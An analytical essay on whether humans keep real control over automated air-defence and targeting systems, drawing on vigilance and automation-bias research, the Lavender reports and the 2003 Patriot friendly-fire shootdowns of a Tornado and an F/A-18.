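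A zone can alert people instead of triggering automatic fire. The US Federal Aviation Administration prohibits flights in airspace over the Navy's submarine bases at Kings Bay, Georgia, and Bangor, Washington. According to the US Air Force, an aircraft entering this airspace alerts the security force, which can then use planned or immediate responses.

Time limits apply at several layers. Commanders can delegate authority for a limited period and declare a control status for a particular area and time. US policy on autonomous weapons, as Work describes it, requires weapons to be designed to finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else to break off or request human input before continuing. Such limits matter especially for loitering munitions. When an authority expires, someone must decide whether to renew it and can use newer information to do so.

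### Whether advance limits amount to human control

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it before it is switched on. The human seems absent only to someone who considers just what happens afterwards. Commanders already release other destructive munitions based on a staff's planning. Deveraux thinks that when a staff trained and certified to use autonomous weapons plans a lawful attack with one, it exercises the judgement that US policy requires. Work likewise points out that this policy does not require a person in or on the loop throughout an engagement.

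A planning staff may have days to work with intelligence reports and legal advice, while an operator facing a fast missile has seconds to act on the information on a screen. If control means informed deliberation, the planners may well have more of it than the operator.

Part of the argument is too broad, however. People design every weapon and decide to use it, so by that reasoning no weapon could ever be outside human control, no matter how loose its limits. Deveraux's practical proposals are more persuasive. A staff would work through a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and commanders would have to report and investigate unintended attacks. These measures would at least let an outsider ask whether the limits were tight enough for the place and time.

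The objection is that people who write limits cannot foresee every situation in which the weapon will fire. They approve a description, and the weapon attacks whatever fits it. In the invented example, the crew decided to shoot at low, fast objects from the north-west that gave no IFF reply. A friendly jet fit that description once its transponder failed, though nobody had decided to shoot at a friendly jet.

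An enemy can also exploit the description. In a scenario in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. In one version, a swarm of robots reacts at once and attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the other, a slower decision process and constraints in the orders prevent the attack. The study, which the weapons maker Raytheon funded, concludes that people can keep control over long distances and times by giving machines well-defined orders and checking them beforehand for logical consistency. But its proposed standard for deceptive environments also requires that a person confirm the identification and that lethal force be authorised. The scenario therefore supports combining advance limits with human approval more than it supports relying on the limits alone.

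Testing can expose some bad rules. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) mentions tests of Aegis doctrine with the Fire Inhibit Switch set to prevent a launch. A crew could presumably use such tests to see which passing tracks a rule would have engaged, but only in that day's traffic and weather. According to guidance quoted by CIMSEC, a naval policy group, the environment affects the choice of missile doctrine and can shorten radar detection range. A crew that expects 20 miles of warning, for example, may get much less.

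Scharre compares these tests with those of stock-trading firms, which run their programs on market data with trading disabled. In 2012 a new program at one such firm, Knight Capital, still malfunctioned when it went live. It made more than a thousand trades a second and ruined the firm within 45 minutes.

Scharre proposes keeping a person present who can depart from the rules. Every machine with the same faulty rule will make the same mistake, while another person in the same position might judge the case differently. Scharre asked Captain Galluch, a naval officer with decades of Aegis experience, about leaving a ship at its most automatic setting with nobody aboard. It was the only question in a four-hour interview that Galluch could not answer immediately. One officer's hesitation is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the lack of confidence in the system that Montgomery found among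 other Aegis operators.

Advance limits seem to give people real control when those who set them can predict fairly well what will meet the conditions. They could do this for the CAPTOR mine, but can do it much less well for a rule that covers a busy stretch of sky for a whole day. A supervising operator can make up for some of what they failed to foresee, but only by noticing in time that the track on the screen is not the kind of object the rule was meant for.

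## Whether the operator has time to judge

The time an operator has to notice such a mismatch depends first on how close the target is when radar detects it. Radar can't detect much beyond the horizon, so a missile flying just above the waves stays hidden until it is fairly close. Its speed then determines how many seconds remain.

### Calculating the time left

With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see a target is about

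4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

The factor 4.12 accounts for the Earth's curvature and the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. The other numbers here are illustrative and do not describe a real ship.

Suppose a ship's antenna is 16 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The radar can first detect the missile at about 26 km, which is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. If the ship has to hit the missile at least 8 km away, the missile covers just under 18 km in between. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, this takes 59 seconds. If the system needs 10 seconds to form a dependable track and the interceptor needs another 10 to fly out, the operator has 39 seconds to judge. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in just under 20 seconds, so the operator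 has no time to judge.

| Arrangement | Radar first sees the missile at | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 26 km | 39 s | None |
| Antenna at 30 m | 32 km | 59 s | 6 s |
| Intercept at 4 km, with a 5 s interceptor flight | 26 km | 57 s | 9 s |
| Track from an aircraft overhead at 3,000 m | 235 km | 12 min | Nearly 4 min |

The last row is an upper limit, because a real radar may not detect a small missile that far away and the enemy may launch from closer in. Even so, a track from an aircraft can add far more time than a taller mast or a later intercept.

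These figures hold only if the operator is looking at the right track from the moment it appears and has nothing else to do. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, the operator has less than 10 seconds for each.

A high-flying aircraft gives the crew more time. The same antenna could in principle detect an airliner flying at 10,000 metres from more than 400 km away. At 250 metres per second, the airliner would take almost half an hour to reach the ship. A crew that mistakes it for an attacker at the last moment has probably lost time in some other way, such as by noticing it late.

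### Watching for something rare

Automation has changed what the operator does with these seconds. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes air defence crews moving from direct control to supervisory control. In supervisory control, they monitor a computer that runs the process and step in when it goes wrong, which people are not very good at doing.

Research on vigilance began in 1943, when the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of the task, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported an occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Hawley and colleagues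 say that even highly motivated operators can watch effectively for only about half an hour when little is happening.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may still be able to tell but want more evidence before they report anything, or they may have stopped looking. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when two teams using similar methods reached opposite conclusions about the first two explanations. Some recent experiments that Hemmerich and colleagues review favour the second and third. For someone supervising an automatic weapon, the rare signal is a wrong engagement, so an operator who wants more evidence before objecting will let more doubtful shots go ahead.

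The size of the effect at a real console is hard to estimate. The classic experiments showed people about 30 signals an hour, and wrong engagements are far rarer than that. In one experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate review, people caught a smaller share of the targets when targets were less common. This suggests that the laboratory figures may overstate how many wrong engagements a crew would catch. But missile crew members have colleagues, training and a strong reason to stay alert, unlike a volunteer watching a clock hand.

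Supervisors can also lose situational awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. According to Hawley and colleagues, people who have been out of the control loop are slower to detect an abnormal event and take longer to act after detecting it. In the first example above, a 15-second delay would use more than a third of the operator's time. Designers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can fill in a log without thinking.

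Over months, operators also lose skills that the machine has taken over. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who worried that automated systems were "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work by hand. Later operators may never acquire those skills, yet they can't recognise a fault unless they know what correct behaviour looks like.

### Accepting wrong advice

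An attentive operator may still accept a machine's mistake. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction or recommendation from it.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an extreme result from a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which 40 people watched simple gauges while doing a tracking task. All but one made errors of commission, meaning they followed automated advice even though other indications contradicted it and they could have checked it.

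When the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a new target (*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*). They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave each a paper table of missiles and targets. The students used only the table in one trial, and in the other they also saw symbols showing the computer's ranking of the three possible missiles. For half of the students, extra intelligence that the computer had not considered made its top recommendation wrong.

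The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but students who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those who received a right one (p = .024). Some of those mistakes may have come from the extra intelligence, which gave the students more to take into account. The experiment was also small, with one decision per student in each trial. Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless left recommendations out of the next prototype because of the result. Its computer would find all the missiles able to reach the target, and the operator would choose among them.

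They also cite a cleaner comparison by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, who tested pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong.

The largest experiment on a military task is the survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Patriot crews in Iraq had a similar limit of ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to Cummings. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers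 randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% probability of switching after AI advice. The probability was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, so they had good reason to take advice from a source described as well tested.

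Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group in 9.0%. The researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice score.

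This is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the comparison group. Adjusting for practice scores helps account for the difference in skill, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of it. The public also answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The test covered only errors of commission, so it does not show how well cadets would notice a threat the machine had missed.

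People with relevant training can still judge badly when AI misleads them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten real intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. With the most accurate AI predictions, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of 100% means they no longer distinguished the two, and a larger fall means they worried more about the non-emergencies than the emergencies. They had handled some of these cases easily without AI.

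Other evidence suggests that experts doing their own jobs are less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where such experts did show bias, the evidence was much weaker. The nursing results do not contradict this pattern, because almost all the participants were students.

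Trained weapons crews are therefore probably less prone to automation bias than the members of the public in these experiments. But a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen many correct tracks in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

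### Rejecting right advice

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues think it can be just as harmful, and count USS *Vincennes*'s 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner as an example.

In the experiment, rejecting correct advice appears to be much more common than automation bias. Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are probably far too high. The number of trials analysed nearly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant. Participants who kept an answer that was already correct would then have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

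The earlier survey gives a rougher but safer indication. The AI's advice was right about half the time, so it should have contradicted people in about half the rounds. People changed their answers in 23% of all rounds, so when the advice contradicted them, they kept their own answer slightly more often than they switched. Those who had done well during practice were less willing to switch. This is sensible when their confidence is justified, but it could also lead a skilled operator to dismiss a correct warning.

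Bad experience can also make people reject a machine's advice. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which trust recovered slowly after automation failed. A crew may therefore trust a system too much before its first serious error and too little afterwards, even if its error rate has not changed.

### Approving targets from a list

Whether the operator has time to judge is also a question for Lavender, an Israeli military system used in Gaza, although it does not fire weapons. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups, while a separate system, The Gospel, lists buildings to attack.

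Most of what the public knows about Lavender's use comes from an April 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in *+972*, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets at one point held as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that the military knew the system was only 90% accurate but did little to review its output. In an excerpt in Longreads (2024), one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target early in the war, mainly to check that the person was male, and called the human role a "rubber stamp".

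The Israeli military disputes this. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes its statement that Lavender's output was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to The Conversation, the military also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own rules. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly described the systems' output as preliminary and said that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers review it afterwards.

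Some analysts could have barely examined targets despite a rule requiring them to examine each one, so the statement does not establish what happened. The 20-second figure is also weak evidence of general practice, because it comes from one person. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack. If so, much of the responsibility would shift from the person approving a name to whoever set the required level of confidence.

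If the 90% figure applied to a list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake. Checking that a target was male could have removed women from the list, but it could not have told a fighter from a male civilian.

Such a short check was not physically necessary. A missile crew has 39 seconds because the missile is on its way, but a person on a list will often still be there an hour later, although a particular chance to strike may pass. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 working hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 at ten minutes each. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer check in about 39 days. If reviewers had only seconds, it was largely because commanders wanted more targets than the available staff could examine properly.

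### What helps

The decline in vigilance has simple remedies, supported by fairly good evidence. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. These were laboratory tasks, but short watches and regular test signals with feedback would be easy to try at a real console.

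Making people answer for their decisions also seems to reduce automation bias. Cummings reports a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission if they had been told they would have to justify their strategies and results. Adding more people to a decision might have the opposite effect, because people tend to feel less responsible in a group. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible, though this is based on general research about groups, not on tests with weapons crews.

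The evidence on training is mixed. Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching operators how reliable a system is, why it fails and in which situations. Cummings cites one study in which training reduced automation bias and another that conflicts with it. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit but can't show that training caused it. Operators can use simulators to practice handling known machine errors and keep their manual skills fresh, but simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has discovered.

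Some indirect evidence supports displays that show uncertainty. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the source as extensively tested as when it was still in testing, so at least some users adjust to information about reliability. But the survey described the source's reliability only in general, and an operator needs to know whether a particular track is doubtful. Adding information does not always help, either. In the nursing experiment, notes highlighting relevant patient data did not significantly change the effect of the AI's predictions. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, its display should present the situation without recommending an action. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that, in aviation, interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

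Giving each person fewer decisions has the clearest arithmetic, since it leaves more time for each one, but it may be the least directly tested approach. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with poorer images, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Cutting the workload too far brings back the vigilance problem. Hawley and colleagues warn that too little work can be even more troublesome than too much, and that operators need a coherent job, not just the tasks designers could not automate. Fewer decisions would not help against the 900-metre-per-second missile in the first example, because the operator does not have time to make even one.

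## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. Patriot's job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and according to the Defense Science Board (2005) it had no assigned role in defending against aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

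A crew therefore had grounds to fire only if the system classified the target as a missile. It misclassified the aircraft in both cases, as an anti-radiation missile in March and as a ballistic missile in April. Because the classification determined which rules of engagement applied, these errors gave the crews authority to fire that they would not otherwise have had.

### The Tornado

The best source is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

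Several of the decisions that mattered were made before the flight. A coalition air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land forces commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's batteries. The planners who set speeds and heights for aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait did not account for the location or range of the Patriot batteries. The Tornado followed the published procedures. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the batteries.

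Other people had chosen the criteria Patriot's computer used to recognise an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered the many types available worldwide, but the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. An unnamed senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria.

One of the criteria was the lack of an IFF reply. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 IFF before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The airmen had procedures for flying home without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed. The battery also could not check for Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because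 nobody had loaded the codes. A power failure might have stopped Mode 1 replies too, but the board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The battery's communications suite was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery was therefore operating autonomously in the doctrinal sense, without the wider picture of the airspace that data links would have given it. The board thought that with that picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

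In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence without approval from above. The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the aircraft had begun its descent and before either airman had tried to eject.

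The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two sources may be measuring from different moments. FlightGlobal reported that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board believed that if the crew had delayed, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it, so it matters whether the crew had a minute, which left some time to wait, or 10 seconds, which left hardly any. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained its crews to engage early.

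US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules were not robust enough. Nearly all of the eight contributory factors it listed were in place before the Tornado took off.

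Formally, the crew decided whether to fire. (The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode, so the silence test gives no firm answer here.) But the crew had little to judge by except the computer's label and the missing IFF reply. The computer had already used the missing reply to choose the label, so the crew's check relied partly on the same evidence.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept launchers on standby to get a "second look" before any shot. On 25 March a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted the jet. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns.

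On 2 April, White was returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad with another F/A-18. Patriot batteries had moved north into central Iraq because of explicit threats of chemical attack on the advancing troops, according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations. An E-3 early-warning radar aircraft tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them, but held them as unknown. It did not associate its tracks with the E-3's, so the correct identification of White's aircraft was not attached to the track that Patriot was using.

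Patriot then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. One battery notified the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the targets. The matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre more confident. But batteries with similar radars and software can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

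The decision now lay with the tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the command centre. In Hawley's account, the director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so only keeping the launchers on standby prevented a launch. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired.

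Hawley adds that there was no ballistic missile, and that radar interference had produced a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. While searching for a ballistic missile, the seeker found White's jet.

The published accounts disagree about what the radar detected and what the command centre ordered:

| Account | What the radar detected | What the command centre ordered |
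|---|---|---|
| Central Command, as reported by The Washington Post | The jet, which operators at all three places took for a missile | The launch of two missiles |
| CNA | The jet, which the system misclassified | A switch to operate mode, after which the system fired automatically |
| Hawley (2017) | A false track, with no missile there | Launchers to ready, as preparation |

What could have saved White depends on whether the track was real. If the computer had misclassified the jet, associating its track with the E-3's might well have prevented the shot. If the track was false, White's IFF could not have cleared it, because there would have been no aircraft at that position to reply. The public evidence doesn't settle which happened. Most accounts, including Hawley's own from 2007, describe a misclassified jet, but a false track would explain how operators mistook a jet for a much faster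 missile, which Central Command's summary left open.

The accounts also differ on whether anybody chose to fire, though they may disagree less than they seem to. Hawley calls the director's order "tantamount to an order to engage", so Central Command may have been describing the order's effect. CNA supports Hawley, reporting that the launch followed automatically within seconds.

If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because, under the standby arrangement, a single action both prepared the launchers and released the shot. US doctrine treats these as separate decisions.

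CNA puts more of the blame on human judgement. The operator did not examine the track before giving the order and had not been monitoring the available information, including the report that the aircraft were friendly. Commanders had allowed for a second check, but nobody carried it out.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which was the last chance to stop it. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

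### The Defense Science Board's findings

From August 2003 to June 2004, a Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but the public summary identifies three shortfalls.

Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the task force was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown. The task force wanted the military to fix Mode 4 and to add other protection, such as safe return corridors.

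The links between Patriot, the E-3s and Aegis ships were also weak. The task force thought the military was a long way from routinely sharing and matching tracks across these systems, though people tended to assume it already did. A battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was poor.

Finally, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly sorties far outnumbered missile engagements. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

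Weak communications links contributed to both losses. Poor IFF clearly contributed to the loss of the Tornado, though the British board traced the IFF failure to a fault in that aircraft rather than to Mode 4 in general. The recommendation for more operator involvement is harder to apply to these incidents, because in both of them a person acted shortly before the shot. More involvement would have helped only if that person had used information other than the computer's label, which is presumably why the task force also asked for better displays and training.

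### Why the crews trusted Patriot

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the Army had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. He did not want another reconstruction of the incidents. He described the problem of keeping crews vigilant as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

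Hawley's 2007 report traces the causes to the design. Developers automated functions and left operators to deal with whatever the system could not handle, while paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the warnings were not included in training or procedures. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody verified this in testing.

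Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the problem seem less urgent. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by mastering routines. A crew could become very good at those routines and believe it was ready for combat without having practised on ambiguous tracks. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery's control van and the battalion's command centre. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

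The Ministry of Defence, on the other hand, calls the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", and FlightGlobal calls its operators "newly trained". These descriptions can all be true, because the crew had apparently met the Army's standard but the standard was low. The British board found that the training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

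Because of this history, Hawley believes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Operators who can't tell when the computer is wrong will accept whatever it recommends, so their presence doesn't change the result. The Pentagon had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but according to Hawley, it never clearly defined the term, and officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

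The F/A-18 shootdown fits this view well, since information that might have prevented it was available and the director apparently misunderstood what the order would do. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because the Patriot crew lacked both the Mode 1 codes and a full picture of the airspace, and training would not have supplied either. A more expert crew might have known how broad the criteria for classifying a target as a missile were and waited, but it would still have had to guess the target's identity.

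Hawley had a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But the Defense Science Board and the Army's board also criticised the automatic protocol and the training, although Hawley's team had read the Army board's documents and was not working independently of it. Hawley's account explains why crews failed to catch mistakes better than it explains why the mistakes occurred when they did. Crews from the same training system also carried out the successful engagements.

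### The nine missiles

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where the system predicted they would land, according to a Central Command spokesperson cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

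The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. But they had a short range, and crews had to intercept them at high altitude while protecting large areas because of the fear of chemical warheads. The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

This record shows that Patriot could detect and hit real missiles, which is a good reason not to conclude that the Army should have given up automation. It is much weaker evidence that Patriot could tell when there was no missile, which is what mattered in both shootdowns. Success may also have made crews too trusting of the system. According to FlightGlobal, the battery that destroyed the Tornado had intercepted an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

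### Taking away the authority to fire

Patriot units fight under the operational control of the US Air Force. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation from the Air Force controller. This was a drastic step, since US doctrine normally leaves unit commanders the right to defend themselves.

The new rule addressed both incidents. The Tornado battery, which had fired in self-defence, would have needed permission, and the battalion's tactical director could not have released a shot without higher approval. But Hawley thought the rule took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission and get an answer. Within about a minute, the Tornado battery would have had to send a request through a neighbouring battery to battalion headquarters, have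 somebody pass it to the Air Force, and receive the reply by the same route. If the anti-radiation missile had been real, it might well have struck before the reply arrived.

The war did not test the restriction, because Patriot did not fire again and there were no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot at. The absence of further shootdowns is therefore poor evidence that the rule was good, since batteries that were switched off would have had the same record.

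### Changes to software and training

The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with Weapon Safe, a feature that requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley, who describes it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), says it has the same effect as putting launchers on standby but without the drawbacks. Weapon Safe appears to remove the problem in the F/A-18 case, since readying a launcher no longer counts as consent to fire.

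A larger software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, addressed many of the problems that had surfaced in Iraq. With the update, the Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Two people in a van were no longer enough to make the firing decision, so the new center was meant to give it to a team with a better view of the airspace.

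The test unit began training in autumn 2005. In the operational test that followed, friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. The crews had not met their training objectives before the test, so the failures may reflect their preparation as much as the software. But the Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more skill than the Army's training standard provided, and the Pentagon's chief weapons tester said much the same after a later test. According to Hawley, the request to release the software took little account of these problems.

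Hawley's team also worked with the Army's air defence school to demonstrate better training, in which expert instructors led crews through deliberate practice. The results were positive. Units could then acquire extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught. It also kept moving people to new posts, although research suggests that becoming competent at such a job takes several years of full-time work.

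By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right. The Army had added oversight to engagement decisions, introduced cases like those of 2003 into its training, and begun teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. But its courses had not become much longer, and Hawley reported that incidents of the same kind still occurred when software tests departed from the script.

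The British worked on the problems with the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The RAF also planned to fit its whole Tornado GR4 fleet with a new IFF system by mid-2007.

### The position in 2026

Patriot still has an automatic mode, but the US Army no longer uses it because of past friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). A person must therefore approve every shot, which should prevent another unintended launch like the one that killed White. This gives less protection against a repeat of the Tornado shootdown, because a crew can still approve a shot at an aircraft that the computer has labelled a missile.

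The change is also hard to reconcile with Hawley's 2017 view that engaging ballistic missiles requires more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides. Weapon Safe may partly resolve this conflict if it lets the computer prepare an engagement and then wait for consent.

Crews still have little time. A Patriot officer quoted by AFCENT, the US Air Force's command in the Middle East, said operators may have only 30 seconds to decide. General Caine said the crew defending Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025 expected to have about two minutes to "either succeed or fail", according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*. Soldiers outside the control van turned a key that gave a lieutenant inside it control of the missiles. It is unclear from Caine's description whether the lieutenant still needed the Air Force's permission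 to fire.

The Army command responsible for air defence in the Middle East has shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts*. That total includes other systems' shots as well as Patriot's, and it does not show how many engagements were mistaken. If the Army has stopped using automatic mode, people approved each Patriot shot, probably under much heavier attack than in 2003.

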